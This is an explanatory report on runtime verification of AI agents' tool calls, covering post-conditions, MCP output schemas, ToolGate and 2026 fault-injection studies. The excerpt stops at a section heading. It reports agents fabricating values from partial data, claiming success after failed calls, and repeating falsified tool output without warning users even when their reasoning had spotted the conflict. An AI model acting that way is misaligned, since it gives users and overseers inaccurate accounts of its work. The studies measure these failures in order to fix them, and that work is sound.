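# Runtime verification of AI agents' tool calls: post-conditions, trust levels and their readers

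## What a tool call returns and what a post-condition is

An AI agent is a large language model that can act by using other software. The model only produces text. Ordinary software around it, called the *runtime*, reads that text and picks out any request for an outside program, such as a database, search engine, mail service or command shell. The runtime then runs the program and passes the answer back to the model. A *tool call* is one such request, together with its arguments and the answer.

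Agents usually assume that what a tool call returns is correct. In runtime verification, a separate program, or sometimes a second model, tests whether the call did what it should have after it has run. This program or model is called a *verifier*, and the condition it tests is a *post-condition*. Developers can also turn the results into graded trust levels for the people who read the agent's output.

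### One call, from request to answer

Suppose a bookkeeper asks an agent to record invoice 4471, for 1,250 euros, in the company's accounting system. The model writes structured text that names a tool, `record_invoice`, and gives two arguments, the invoice number and the amount. The runtime parses this text and sends the request to the program that runs the tool.

The Model Context Protocol (2026), a published standard for connecting models to tools, fixes the format of such messages. The request contains the method `tools/call`, the tool's name and its arguments. The response contains a list of content items and a flag, `isError`. In the specification's example, a call to `get_weather` for New York returns a few lines of text (72°F, partly cloudy) and `isError: false`. For the invoice, the text might be "Invoice 4471 recorded", again with `isError: false`. The runtime adds that text to the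 model's input, and the model continues, perhaps with another call or a closing message to the bookkeeper.

Both the text and the flag come from the tool's side. Whoever programmed the tool decided when the flag turns true, and a tool that suppresses an internal error and returns "recorded" produces exactly the same message as one that worked. The response also has a field `resultType` with the value `complete`, which means only that the server is not asking for more input before it finishes and is not evidence about the state of the ledger.

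### When the response and the world disagree

Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026), in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, write a tool call as a tuple (a, r, S, S′). Here a is the action that the agent dispatches, r is the response, S is the true state of the world before the dispatch and S′ the true state after it. In the example, a is `record_invoice(4471, 1250)`, and S and S′ are the accounts before and after. A tool is *atomic* if

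r ≡ (S → S′),

meaning that the response faithfully reflects the change, so that the action either visibly succeeds or visibly fails. Mansoor and colleagues argue that agent research has mostly taken this for granted. Toolformer, a well-known method for training models to call outside programs, treated r as a reliable account of S′.

Ordinary events break this equivalence in real systems. The runtime may stop waiting after thirty seconds and give the model an error, although the server has already written the entry. Then r signals failure even though S′ contains the invoice, and an agent that retries may book 4471 twice. Or the accounting service may create the row, crash before filling in the amount, and still return the standard HTTP success code, so that r signals success while the entry in S′ has no amount. A colleague may also have changed the record since the agent last read it, in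 which case an action that was valid against the old state fails against the new one.

Delayed visibility is harder to handle because the check can give the wrong result even though the call succeeded. A read straight after the write may go to a copy of the database that has not yet received the update, and so return S when the actual state is S′. None of this requires a mistake by the model or a bug in the tool. Mansoor and colleagues describe a *response channel* that leads back to the agent and a separate *effect channel* through which the action changes the world. Distributed systems keep the two apart by design.

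S covers the whole world, so S′ also includes whatever other people did in the meantime. No real response encodes all of that, so atomicity in practice requires only that one can tell from r alone whether the call's intended changes took place. Read-only tools also fit the tuple. A currency lookup changes nothing, but it can return last week's exchange rate, and then r disagrees with S. If nothing in the response signals the problem, the call is a *silent failure*.

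### Conditions before and after

The post-condition is much older than language models. In 1969 Hoare, in *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming*, introduced a notation that programmers now write as {P} t {Q}: if P holds before the program t starts, then Q holds when t finishes. P is the pre-condition and Q the post-condition. Q need not name particular values. Hoare's worked example is a program that divides by repeated subtraction, and its post-condition is a relation: the numerator equals the remainder plus the divisor times the quotient, and the remainder is smaller than the divisor. For the invoice, a reasonable triple is:

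- **P:** the accounts are open and contain no entry for invoice 4471.
- **t:** `record_invoice(4471, 1250)`
- **Q:** the accounts contain exactly one entry for invoice 4471, its amount is 1,250 euros and its status is RECORDED.

Hoare's triple describes a program's results only if the program terminates successfully. After a timeout, the caller cannot tell whether the tool is still running, has crashed, or has finished but its reply was lost, so the triple gives no guarantee when the bookkeeper would most want one. Hoare also wanted to prove Q from the program's source code, but an agent's developer rarely has that code for someone else's accounting service and has to test Q on each call instead.

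Meyer built the two conditions into a programming language, Eiffel, and in *Applying "Design by Contract"* (1992) explained them as a contract between a client (the calling code) and a supplier (the routine it calls). His example is a Paris courier who, for 100 francs, delivers a package of at most 5 kilograms within four hours. In Eiffel, the programmer writes the client's duties under `require` and the supplier's under `ensure`, and the language can test both while the program runs. A failed pre-condition means the client has a bug, and a failed post-condition means the supplier does. The keyword `old` lets a post-condition refer to a value from before the call, as in "the number of children is the old number plus one".

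The same division of blame applies to agents. If the agent sends 1,250 and the ledger shows 12,500, the tool is at fault and the post-condition fails. If the agent itself sends 12,500 by mistake, the tool records that amount, and a post-condition that compares the ledger with the *arguments* passes despite the error. Only a comparison with the bookkeeper's request or the invoice would expose it.

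How much a post-condition catches also depends on how completely someone has written it down. For their own invoice task, Mansoor and colleagues use

C(S′) = [row exists] ∧ [row.invoice_id = a.invoice_id] ∧ [row.amount = a.amount].

They correctly warn that a half-written entry would satisfy the first clause alone. But their task also requires the agent to create a corresponding record and set its status to RECORDED, and the formula tests neither. It also doesn't count rows, so a duplicate entry would pass. And because it refers only to S′, it cannot distinguish a row that this call created from one that was already there. Meyer's `old` would help with that, but it requires a reading before the call, and on a shared system other people's entries can make the comparison unreliable. Meyer noted a version of this problem with several processors at work, where another client can fill a queue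 after a caller finds room in it but before the caller inserts its item.

*Runtime verification* is the study of such checks on running systems. *Monitoring Java Programs with Java PathExplorer* (Havelund and Roşu, 2001) describes an early tool that altered compiled Java programs to emit events for monitoring while they ran. *Introduction to Runtime Verification*, by Bartocci, Falcone and colleagues, traces the field to a workshop founded the same year. *A Brief Account of Runtime Verification* (Leucker and Schallhart, 2008) defines it as the discipline of checking whether *a run* of a system satisfies or violates a given property. Model checking determines whether *all* runs of a model of the system satisfy the property.

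The narrower question is easier to answer and requires no model of the system, so it suits black boxes such as a rented accounting service, whose internals the agent's developer can't see. But the answer covers less, since a pass for invoice 4471 doesn't prove anything about invoice 4472.

### What a check after the call can look at

A verifier that runs after the call can check whether the returned value, r, has the right form, whether the amount in it is 1,250, or whether a currency lookup returned a plausible rate. These checks need only the response and perhaps a second source to compare it with, but they cannot show that the ledger changed.

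To examine the effect, the change from S to S′, the verifier has to query the accounting system separately and compare the entry it finds with the one that should be there. The query should be read-only. Mansoor and colleagues insist on this because a verifier may have to query several times. Meyer had already required that functions in Eiffel's assertions leave the program's state unchanged. The verifier's reading can be more or less independent of the tool's. If both come from the same faulty cache, the second reading adds very little.

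The agent's later report to the user is not part of the tuple. The tool may return the right text and the ledger may hold the right entry, but the agent may still write that it recorded invoice 4471 and emailed the supplier when it never called the mail tool. Or the call may fail and return a plain error, and the agent may still report success. A verifier can catch such claims by comparing the report with a record of the calls that the runtime executed. A check on r or S′ would miss them, because both can be correct when the report is false.

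### Before the call, after the call, after the run

Checks can also come before the call or after the whole task. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a systematic review of 38 studies, distinguishes three types of verification by when they happen. *Pre-execution* verification examines a full plan before any action, *runtime* verification examines each action just before the agent carries it out (or a few steps ahead), and *post-hoc* verification analyses the complete record once the task is over. The review counts 15 studies as pre-execution, 8 as runtime and 6 as post-hoc, with no defined moment for the other 9. StateMirror (Shan, Huo and colleagues, 2026), a system for coding agents, checks a proposed command before it runs. It works out what the command presupposes and looks in the live project to see whether, for instance, the module that the command imports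 exists. Such a check can prevent a bad call, but it cannot detect a timeout or a half-finished write, which happens only after the call is sent. A review of the finished run can find those, but too late to stop the agent from building on them.

In this report, "runtime verification" means checking the result of each tool call while the agent is still working. Dantas and colleagues' survey uses the term for a check made before each action. This report's usage agrees with the older definition by Leucker and Schallhart, in which a monitor reads what a system has done so far and returns a verdict. A check after a call cannot undo it, but can stop the agent from relying on a bad result in its next step.

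### Verdicts and error rates

A *verdict* is the result of one check: pass, fail or unknown. Leucker and Schallhart argue that using only two values, though simpler, would mislead, because a monitor should not answer true or false while the run could still continue in a way that leads to the opposite answer. For the property "no second entry for invoice 4471 ever appears", the verdict is fail once a second entry appears. Until then it is unknown, because one could still be added.

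Mansoor and colleagues also give their verifiers three outcomes, for a more practical reason. If the entry is missing one second after the call, the write may have failed or the database copy may be lagging. The verifier can wait and read again. Logic alone can't determine the deadline, so somebody has to decide for each tool how long the verifier should wait before "unknown" becomes "fail".

Verifiers make mistakes of their own, and two rates describe them:

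- **Miss rate:** the share of wrong results that the check lets pass.
- **False alarm rate:** the share of correct results that the check rejects.

The share of a verifier's rejections that are mistaken depends on how often calls go wrong, as well as on the verifier's own error rates. Suppose 50 out of 1,000 invoice calls go wrong, and the verifier has a miss rate of 10% and a false alarm rate of 2%. It catches 45 of the wrong calls but also rejects 19 of the 950 correct ones, so 19 of its 64 rejections (30%) are mistaken. If only 10 calls go wrong, the same verifier catches 9 and rejects about 20 correct ones, so more than two thirds of its rejections are mistaken.

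Published results often use other measures. On 2,508 labelled actions, Shan and colleagues report a precision of 0.940 for StateMirror, meaning that 94% of its warnings were justified, and an F1 score of 0.817. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, where recall is the share of bad calls that the system catches. These figures imply a recall of about 0.72 and so a miss rate of roughly 28%, which can't be calculated from precision alone. The false alarm rate can't be calculated from these two scores, because it also depends on how many of the 2,508 actions were sound.

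When StateMirror cannot decide whether a requirement holds, it lets the requirement pass and records the uncertainty. This causes fewer false alarms but lets more bad calls through than failing the requirement would. If the tool writes to a ledger, a missed bad call leaves a wrong entry in the books, and a false alarm can trigger a retry that enters invoice 4471 a second time.

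## How often agents accept wrong tool results

Without a verifier, the agent is the only check between a wrong tool result and the user. It can compare the result with information it already has, call the tool again, or tell the user that the result looks odd. In autumn 2026 several groups measured how often agents do any of this. Most used *fault injection*, in which they put software between the agent and its tools, deliberately corrupted some of the tools' results, and compared what the agent did with a known correct answer.

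### When a tool returns half the data

Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, built a testbed called RetryRealistic, in which agents work with real files and permissions, small SQL databases, a local web server and a restricted command shell. It has 30 tasks of two to seven tool calls, each with a known answer and a second way to reach it. The experimenters sabotaged one chosen call in each task. Most of their nine fault types produce an error, such as a timeout, a locked database or a refused permission. Under *partial success*, though, the tool responds normally but with part of the data missing or altered, and *malformed output* also contains damaged data. Some faults are transient, so a retry has an even chance of working. Others, including both kinds of damaged data, recur on every retry, so the agent has to find another source or report that the data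 are unavailable.

Four agents produced 2,100 faulted runs. A separate model, Claude Opus 5.5, compared each final answer with the known one and sorted it into one of three groups. Two of these groups are *fabricated* answers, which assert a wrong or unsupported value, and *honest failures*, which report that the data were unavailable or give no result.

| Agent | Fabricated | Correct | Honest failure |
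|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4 | 5.5% | 67.6% | 26.9% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 18.7% | 33.0% | 48.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 19.0% | 62.9% | 18.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 25.9% | 18.9% | 55.2% |

"Fabricated" is a harsh word for some of these answers. One agent reported total revenue of $32,000 instead of $48,750 because the tool returned only half of the rows, which the agent added up correctly. The results also cover only faulted runs, so the agents might have given some of the wrong answers even without the faults.

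Fabrication rates varied widely with the kind of fault. Agents fabricated in 38.3% of partial-success runs, 16.4% of runs with malformed output and 6.1% of runs with a locked database. When the operating system refused permission, 78.1% of runs ended in honest failure. The 38.3% probably underestimates how often agents fabricate when data really are incomplete, because in 84 of the 307 runs where the fault fired there was nothing to damage (for example, the tool had returned a single row). Kaynar and colleagues conclude that the fault matters more than the model. The fault does explain 1.6 times as much of the variance in fabrication, but both shares are small, at about 6% for the fault and 4% for the model.

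When faults persisted, agents that repeated a visibly failing call three or more times fabricated an answer in 7.0% of runs, compared with 20.7% for agents that retried once or not at all. Partial or malformed data give an agent no visible failure to retry. In 554 of 609 runs with such data, the agent repeated the call at most once, and 27.8% of those runs ended in fabrication. Kaynar and colleagues call this *silent ingestion*, meaning that the agent accepts faulty data on first contact, without retrying or flagging them, and bases its answer on them.

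Retry counts alone can't establish the cause, since agents that retry may differ in other ways. A further experiment therefore kept the task, the sabotaged call and the persistence of the fault the same, and varied only what the tool returned. Agents fabricated answers in 35.2% of runs when the tool returned misleading partial data, 19.8% when it returned a valid but empty result, and 16.0% when it stated that the data were unavailable. Between the first and last of these conditions, the fabrication rate fell from 25% to 0% for DeepSeek-V4, but only from 37% to 33% for the smallest Llama.

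### With and without an error message

Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, measured an earlier step, whether the agent treats a bad result as a problem at all. The 24 tasks come from the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, a public test of tool use whose environments (a file system, a trading interface, travel booking and others) run as ordinary Python programs. Each trial contains at most one fault. Three of the four fault types (a timeout, a missing tool and a renamed parameter) produce an error message. The fourth lets the call succeed but changes the returned value, for instance by shifting a number by 20 to 60 percent or dropping an item from a list. Calls after the fault work normally.

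Six models ran 1,920 trials. Kraishan analysed 1,694 of them, excluding those in which a planned fault did not occur. A judge model read the tool result and the agent's next words to decide whether the agent had treated the result as a problem. The judge was not told whether there had been a fault. Agents treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of trials with an error message and 58.8% of trials with a wrong value and no error message. They also did so in 26.8% of fault-free trials in which the call had succeeded.

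The agent, as a verifier of its own tools, misses 41% of silent errors and questions 27% of correct results. If the 50 wrong calls out of 1,000 in the earlier invoice example were all silent errors, the agent would question about 29 of them and 255 of the correct ones, so nine out of ten of its doubts would be unfounded. These rates are rough, because the judge agreed with a human coder on 86% of a sample, and an agent that had doubts but didn't write them down counted as not noticing.

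The six models formed three pairs, each made up of a standard model and a reasoning variant that works through a problem at length before acting. The reasoning variants treated faults as problems 9.3 percentage points *less* often, but changed their next action 10.4 points more often and recovered equally well. Three pairs are too few for a general rule, and the clearest difference came from one family, Qwen3. Kaynar and colleagues found that reasoning helps. When they made the same agents act without writing out any thoughts, fabrication rose from 17.3% to 25.6%, and to 52% on partial data. The two findings are compatible because Kraishan's prompt told all the models to work step by step, so some written reasoning may help a good deal while longer private deliberation adds little.

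In Kraishan's trials, silent errors had little apparent effect on the final state of the environment. Runs with a corrupted value ended in the same state as a fault-free run 60.4% of the time, and two fault-free runs matched each other only 63.3% of the time. This comparison misses errors that don't change the environment, such as when an agent reads a wrong balance and repeats it to the user.

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *RITE*, scored the final answer instead and found that wrong tool results clearly damaged it. They took 167 test points from nine e-commerce workflows already running on an industrial platform, with tasks such as recommending products or summarising a sales livestream. At each point the agent receives a record of the work so far, containing the right value, a plausible wrong one or an explicit error, and then continues by itself. In one example, a viewer who mostly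 watches local football gets the interest label "blockchain" because a single video mentioned fan tokens. Every model meets the same error after the same history, whereas in most other experiments, whether and when an agent meets the fault depends on its earlier actions.

When the tool returned the right value, the ten models completed 72–83% of the tasks. They completed 51–56% with an open error and 28–40% with a silent one. Claude Opus 4.8, which did best with silent errors, fell from 76.5% to 40.3%. Zhang and colleagues say that silent errors roughly halve success. That is about right for the two closed models, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, but the eight open-weight models lost 57–66% of their successes.

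Agents noticed the silent error in only 21–34% of runs. This measure is stricter than Kraishan's because the agent had to identify the anomaly and act on it. The experiment was designed so that calling the original tool again with the same arguments would return the right value. Among runs in which the agent noticed the error, 65.5% succeeded if it made that call and 38.7% if it didn't. In one run that failed despite the repeated call, the agent recovered the correct timestamps and used them in its next call, but then redefined the time window by its own rule and picked the wrong comment.

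Agents handled wrong categories worse than wrong numbers. When a tool returned a category that was too broad or too narrow, agents noticed in about 10% of runs and completed 14% of tasks. They noticed shifted numbers in 34% of runs, but still completed only 22% of those tasks.

### Wrong answers in place of right ones

An agent that repeats a false search result may have had no better information. To account for this, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) used two measures in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*. The *adoption rate* is the share of runs in which the agent's final answer repeats false content from a tool. The *override rate* is the same share, counting only questions that the model answers correctly without the tool in at least two of three attempts.

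Researchers tested 14 models by falsifying the answers of three tools. The first was web search. For each of 418 factual questions, they had another model rewrite the search results so that they all supported the same plausible wrong answer, such as that Olaf Scholz, the former German chancellor, is still in office. The second tool was a sub-agent, another language model that summarises documents. The third was a program that runs code. They multiplied or divided its numerical outputs by a hidden factor and sometimes reversed the sign.

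On average, agents adopted the false content in 68.0% of search runs, 40.1% of sub-agent runs and 35.5% of code runs. The override rates were 56.4%, 26.8% and 33.5%, respectively. Trusting a search engine over memory is often sensible, especially for facts that change, which partly explains the search rates. But the override rate for search stayed above half even for facts that never change. Every model could name Laika as the first animal to orbit the Earth, yet several switched to the monkey Albert II after reading false results. When the search results gave an implausible answer taken from an unrelated question, such as "11" for the German chancellor, agents still repeated it in 12.6% of runs.

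The models differed most with the code tool. GPT-5.4-nano solved 93.6% of the arithmetic problems by itself, but adopted the tool's falsified output on 60.2% of those. Muse Glimmer-30B, an open-weight model from Meta, did so on 4.7% of the problems it could solve. When the experimenters put the same false outputs into the user's message, average adoption across six models fell from 40.2% to 1.8%. The agents' access to tools also differed between these conditions, so the message format may not explain the whole drop. There was no such drop for search and sub-agent results.

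Several models accepted wrong tool results even though their reasoning text already contained an objection. For two Qwen3 reasoning models, this text mentioned a conflict in 88–96% of the code runs in which they adopted the wrong number, and gave the correct value in 64–73% of them. Across search and code, only 4.2% of the final answers that adopted false content carried a warning, so users almost never saw the doubt that a developer might find in the reasoning.

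*When Tools Silently Lie* (Tao and Yin, 2026) tests a case in which accepting a wrong result is harder to excuse, because the agent still has access to the correct data. In its benchmark, ToxicBench, an agent answers questions about small tables. The tables are correct, but a proxy alters what the analysis tool returns, for example by attaching the highest revenue to the wrong store. With GPT-5.4-mini in three common agent frameworks, success on 118 tasks was 92–99% with unaltered results and 26–39 percentage points lower in the altered condition. Only 74–86% of runs in that condition contained an alteration, so the effect on agents that received one was larger. On a smaller set of numerical tasks in one of the frameworks, success fell from 100% to 32% for GPT-5.4-mini and from 100% to 68% for the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6.

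### Silent failures in real tools

These experiments used planted errors. In *Silent Failures in Agent–Tool Interaction*, Singh, Gopalan and Narayanan (2026) looked for existing failures in ToolUniverse, a collection of scientific tools for agents. They count an interaction as a silent failure if the call appears successful, the information is insufficient for the task (for example, incomplete, transformed or ambiguous), and neither the agent nor the user gets adequate notice of this.

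The researchers used a model to propose likely failures from each tool's documentation, then turned these into test queries. Two of the researchers rechecked the results for 15 underlying databases and resources by hand and confirmed 91 failures in 198 test cases. Of the failures, 52 arose in the API, the interface through which programs query a database, and 25 in the wrapper, the code that adapts this interface for the agent. The website of AMPSphere, a database of antimicrobial peptides, displays each peptide's predicted activity, but its API leaves those fields out. The wrapper for ClinVar, a database of genetic variants, drops the field that shows which submissions count towards a variant's overall classification.

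Misreadings by the agent were less common. In one case, the agent treated a ChIP-Atlas score as a general confidence value, although the documentation defines the score as −10 · log₁₀(Q), where Q is a measure of statistical significance.

Each test case targeted a suspected failure, so 91 out of 198 is not a failure rate for scientific tools, as Singh and colleagues also warn. The audit does show that incomplete answers without an error, the kind that most often misled the agents in RetryRealistic, occur in working systems. Leaving a field out of a wrapper is enough to cause one, without an attacker or a crash.

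### Definitions and models

The percentages above count different things, so averaging them would be a mistake. The 6–26% range in RetryRealistic includes faults with clear error messages, which agents usually handle honestly, whereas the 68.0% for web search covers only false content that the experimenters made plausible. The studies also differ in whether the agent could have recovered by calling the same tool again.

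| Study | What counts as a bad outcome | Does repeating the call give clean data? | Strongest or most recent agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaynar and colleagues | Final answer asserts a wrong or unsupported value | Not if the data are partial or malformed | DeepSeek-V4, Claude Haiku 4.5 |
| Kraishan | Agent doesn't treat the bad result as a problem | Yes | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
| Yang and colleagues | Final answer repeats the false content | No | Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.4, Grok 4.6 (search only) |
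| Tao and Yin | Final answer is wrong | Depends on the condition | Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4-mini |
| Zhang and colleagues | Final answer doesn't resolve the query | Yes | Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 |
| Singh and colleagues | Insufficient information without notice | Usually not, because the interface omits it | Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite |

Much of the evidence concerns small, cheap or older models. Half of RetryRealistic's runs used two Llama models from 2024. Only RITE and one part of the overreliance study used large commercial models from 2026. In that part of the overreliance study, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6 adopted false search results about half the time on a subset of the questions, with override rates of 33–40%. None of the studies tested an agent as recent as Claude Opus 5.5, which Kaynar and colleagues used only as a judge. Stronger models generally did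 better, and newer ones may do better still, but the best agents tested were far from reliable.

### Asking the model to check

Telling agents to be careful, the simplest remedy, did not help in one test. Kraishan added a line to the prompt of the two Claude Haiku 4.5 variants, asking them to check briefly after every call that the result was as expected. The share of silent errors that the variants treated as problems went from 60.6% to 59.6%. The test covered only one instruction and one model family, so it doesn't rule out better prompts.

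Kaynar and colleagues told their agents to report unavailable data and never to state a value that no tool had returned. Fabrication fell from 17.3% to 13.7%, with most of the drop on faults that returned an explicit error. On partial data, it went from 38% to 40%. An agent can add up half the rows without knowing that the rest are missing, and so think it has followed the instruction.

More specific prompts worked somewhat better. When Yang and colleagues asked six models to compare tool results with their own knowledge, the models adopted false search results 67.6% of the time, down from 75.4%. But their accuracy with *correct* search results also fell, from 94.2% to 90.9%. Telling the models to verify conflicting results through further tool calls reduced adoption from 75.4% to 70.0% for search and from 40.2% to 30.4% for code, with almost no loss of accuracy. The small effect on search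 is unsurprising, because every new search returned the same false information.

Reliability labels made little difference. The models adopted false search results labelled "Low" reliability 70.3% of the time, against 74.9% for those labelled "High". Further training also helped little. The best of the main training methods reduced adoption by 4.7 points and lowered accuracy on correct results by 1.7 points. Yet a simple classifier using the internal activations of three open-weight models could distinguish correct from falsified code outputs almost perfectly, so the models contained information about the error even when their answers didn't reflect it. Directly adjusting the activations reduced adoption, but only one of the three models clearly became more accurate on false outputs, and strong adjustments made all three less accurate on correct ones.

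In RITE, Zhang and colleagues had three models treat every tool result as potentially unreliable and reflect on it before using it. The models noticed more errors and went back to the source more often (more than three times as often for GLM-5.2). Final success improved only modestly, and it did not improve at all for Claude Opus 4.8.

ToxicBench gives the clearest account of when checking works, as Tao and Yin varied the evidence a check could find. When the proxy altered only the first eligible result, Claude Haiku 4.5 answered 89% of tasks correctly in a single run. Adding a second, independent run with no instruction to verify raised this to 100%. Giving the second run the first answer and asking it to check the source data yielded 90%, or 97% with a checklist. The ranking of these methods is uncertain because, on a sample of 20 tasks, human graders scored the verification prompt without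 the checklist higher than the automatic scorer did. The graders confirmed that a second run improved accuracy, though it also more than doubled the time per task.

That gain disappears if the data is also corrupted the second time. In a smaller experiment with 24 tasks, agents that received clean data the second time answered correctly in 48 of 48 attempts when they started afresh, and in 47 of 48 when they reviewed their earlier work. When all the relevant data was still corrupted, they answered correctly in 0 of 48 attempts with either method. Tao and Yin also ran 1,572 trials in which the proxy could corrupt later calls as well. In 101 of them, the agent made a fresh check and still gave the false answer, and in 78 of those, every relevant check had returned corrupted data.

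Asking a model to check for itself therefore helps a little, and how much depends on whether the model looks again, whether the second reading is correct, and whether the model then uses it. A program can take over the first step by running after every call, whether or not anything looks suspicious. None of these experiments tested such a program as a post-condition on each call. The closest was a monitor that Kaynar and colleagues added to RetryRealistic, which compares the final answer with the tool outputs. It misses most errors from truncated data because the numbers did come from a tool. Agents' high miss rates therefore don't show that executable checks would miss few errors. A row count would have exposed the revenue of 32,000 only if the developer knew how many rows to expect, and a program that rereads a table through a corrupt proxy gets the same false data as the agent.

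## Checking the value a tool returns

The response is the easiest thing for a verifier to test, because the runtime already has it. Suppose `record_invoice` returns five fields: invoice number 4471, supplier S-208, amount 1,250.00, value-added tax (VAT) 199.58 and status RECORDED. The amount includes VAT at 19%. A verifier can run five kinds of check on these fields, each needing more outside knowledge than the one before.

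| Check | Compares the response with | Wrong response that passes | Why the next check fails it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schema and type | A list of required fields and their types | Amount −1,250.00 | An invoice amount must be positive |
| Range and format | Limits on each field | Invoice 4417 | The request was for 4471 |
| Agreement with the request | The call's arguments or the user's instruction | Supplier S-802 | An earlier lookup gave S-208 |
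| Agreement with known state | Facts from earlier calls | VAT 237.50 | The VAT contained in 1,250.00 is 199.58 |
| Recomputation | A second calculation or source | Status RECORDED, but the ledger has no entry | Only a reading of the ledger would show this |

Passing a later check doesn't guarantee passing an earlier one. The VAT can be right on an entry for the wrong invoice, so a developer should run every check that applies.

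Range limits catch only gross errors. In Kraishan's experiment, the planted errors shifted numbers by 20 to 60 percent. An amount of 1,250 euros would become at most 2,000, still an ordinary amount for an invoice. A tighter limit would catch more errors but also reject the occasional genuine large invoice.

If a tool copies a value from its arguments into its reply, a match with the request is little evidence that it stored the right value. A tool that is asked to record invoice 4471 and builds its reply this way will return "Invoice 4471 recorded" whatever it wrote to the ledger. The check is informative only for fields that the tool reads back from the stored record.

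It can be hard to tell from a single response that a tool ignored an argument. *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?* (2026), an audit of agent test environments, includes an "Ignored Argument" rule and compares it to a *metamorphic relation*, a condition on the results of two related calls. The verifier can check this condition without knowing the right answer to either call. For example, a currency converter should return twice as much for 2,500 euros as for 1,250, and a converter that ignores the amount would fail. But the second call is safe only if the tool changes nothing.

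Known facts can go out of date. An invoice's supplier stays the same, but an account balance changes, so comparing a correct new balance with an old one can produce a false error.

Recomputation is the most demanding of the five checks, though checking an answer is sometimes much easier than finding it. A verifier can test the post-condition of Hoare's division program without doing any division. In ToxicBench, a program could have recalculated the top-earning store from the source tables. Web search results can't be checked so easily. The false results that Yang and colleagues planted all agreed with each other, so a verifier could have detected them only by consulting a source outside the search tool.

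### Output schemas in the Model Context Protocol

Under the current Model Context Protocol specification, dated 28 July 2026, a tool may declare an `outputSchema`, a machine-readable description of the fields and types its results should have. If it does, the server *must* return structured results that conform to the schema, and the client, which is the runtime's side of the connection, *should* validate them. "Should" lets a client skip validation if it has a good reason. Clients should validate all results before passing them to the model, but the specification doesn't define what that involves when there is no schema.

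The Model Context Protocol changelog, *Key Changes* (2026), lists two extensions. An output schema may now use any keyword of JSON Schema 2020-12, the standard language for such descriptions, and a structured result may be any JSON value, such as a bare list or number. A developer can write many range and format checks into the schema, such as requiring an amount above zero and a four-digit invoice number. The schema still can't require the invoice number to be 4471, because the server publishes the schema before the call and the schema can't refer to the call's arguments. The extensions can also cause false alarms, because older clients may reject a structured result that isn't a JSON object, according to the protocol's proposal for the extensions.

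Even a schema that names the right unit may not enforce it. In the specification's weather example, the temperature field has the type "number" and the description "Temperature in celsius". Validators check the type but not the description, so they would accept 72 from a service that reports Fahrenheit. An upper limit of 60 would reject that value but accept a Fahrenheit reading of 30, which would then be misread as 30 degrees Celsius.

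The schema may not cover what the model reads. A tool's result has a text part and a structured part, and the schema applies only to the structured part. According to *Structured output*, in the documentation of the Model Context Protocol's official Python software kit, a language model sees only the text. The protocol's specification recommends repeating the structured data in the text, but in one of its examples the text is a sentence about two users and the structured part is a list of their records. If the sentence gave the wrong names, the list would still pass validation. A runtime can prevent this by giving the model the validated data instead of the tool's text.

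Few tools declare an output schema. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026) found that 234 of 1,856 tools (13%) declared one, although all 1,856 had the required input schema. Declared schemas are usually well formed. *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (2026) found no fatal schema errors in 2,766 tools from 195 servers. But a well-formed schema can be too loose, and the server may not follow it.

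Two user reports illustrate these problems. *Xcode 26.3 MCP server output missing `structredContent`* says that the server in Apple's programming environment declares an output schema but returns no structured content. The schema requires only a text field called `message`, so almost any sentence would have satisfied it. *Cursor keeps on validating MCP structuredContent for "isError":true* describes a false alarm in a code editor, which checked a tool's explicit error against the schema for successful results and reported a missing `data` field. If such a validation error replaces the tool's original message, the agent loses the information it needs to recover.

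Schemas also can't detect a change in what a value means. If the accounting service began to return amounts in cents, 125000 would still be a valid positive number. Comparing that number with the request would expose the change. *ToolContractGate* (2026), a system that compares each request with an approved version of the tool's interface, treats changes in a backend's behaviour that leave every visible declaration the same as a separate problem.

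### How ToolGate decides what to accept

*ToolGate* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) checks each tool result against a post-condition before the result reaches the model. Its runtime keeps a *trusted state*, which is a set of triples, each with a key, a value and a type. One triple might hold the key `location`, the value "New York" and the type text. The paper calls this state S. This report uses M instead, because the state is the runtime's own record and not the true state of the world, and writes Mₖ for its contents at step k.

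Each tool t has a contract {P} t {Q}. The pre-condition P is a test on M alone, and the post-condition Q is a test on M and the returned value r. A call then goes through these steps:

1. The model describes the tool it needs. The runtime retrieves and ranks candidate tools, and skips any whose P is false in Mₖ.
2. The runtime generates the arguments for the first remaining candidate, runs the tool and receives r.
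3. The runtime computes the acceptance value A. It is 1 if Q(Mₖ, r) is true and r is well formed, and 0 otherwise.
4. If A = 1, the runtime sets Mₖ₊₁ = Update(Mₖ, r) and passes the result to the model. If A = 0, then Mₖ₊₁ = Mₖ, and the runtime discards the result.
5. After a rejection, the runtime excludes that tool for the rest of the task and tries the next candidate. If no candidate passes, the task ends in failure.

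In one example, a user asks about today's weather in New York, and M starts with that place and date. The first tool returns a temperature of 72 and the word "sunny". Its contract also requires humidity, so the runtime rejects the reply and calls a second tool, which returns the humidity. The user only asked what the weather was like, so the first reply was probably good enough.

The same contract would accept a complete weather report for Boston, because it tests that the three fields exist and have the right types but not which place they describe. It doesn't test the temperature unit either. Neither reply contains one, yet the model's answer to the user gives the temperature as 72°F. Requiring an exact match on place names would also cause problems, because the second tool gives its location as "New York, NY".

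ToolGate's existing mechanism would allow a stronger check. M can hold the invoice number from the bookkeeper's original request, and a post-condition Q that compared the returned value r with that number would also catch a wrong number in the agent's own arguments.

Liu and colleagues sketch a proof that if all contracts are sound and the starting state is consistent, every later state is consistent too. A contract is sound if every result it accepts leaves M well typed and free of contradictions. The values in M can still be false. For example, last week's exchange rate passes a test for a positive number and enters M, which the system prompt describes to the model as verified facts.

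### Results of the ToolGate experiments

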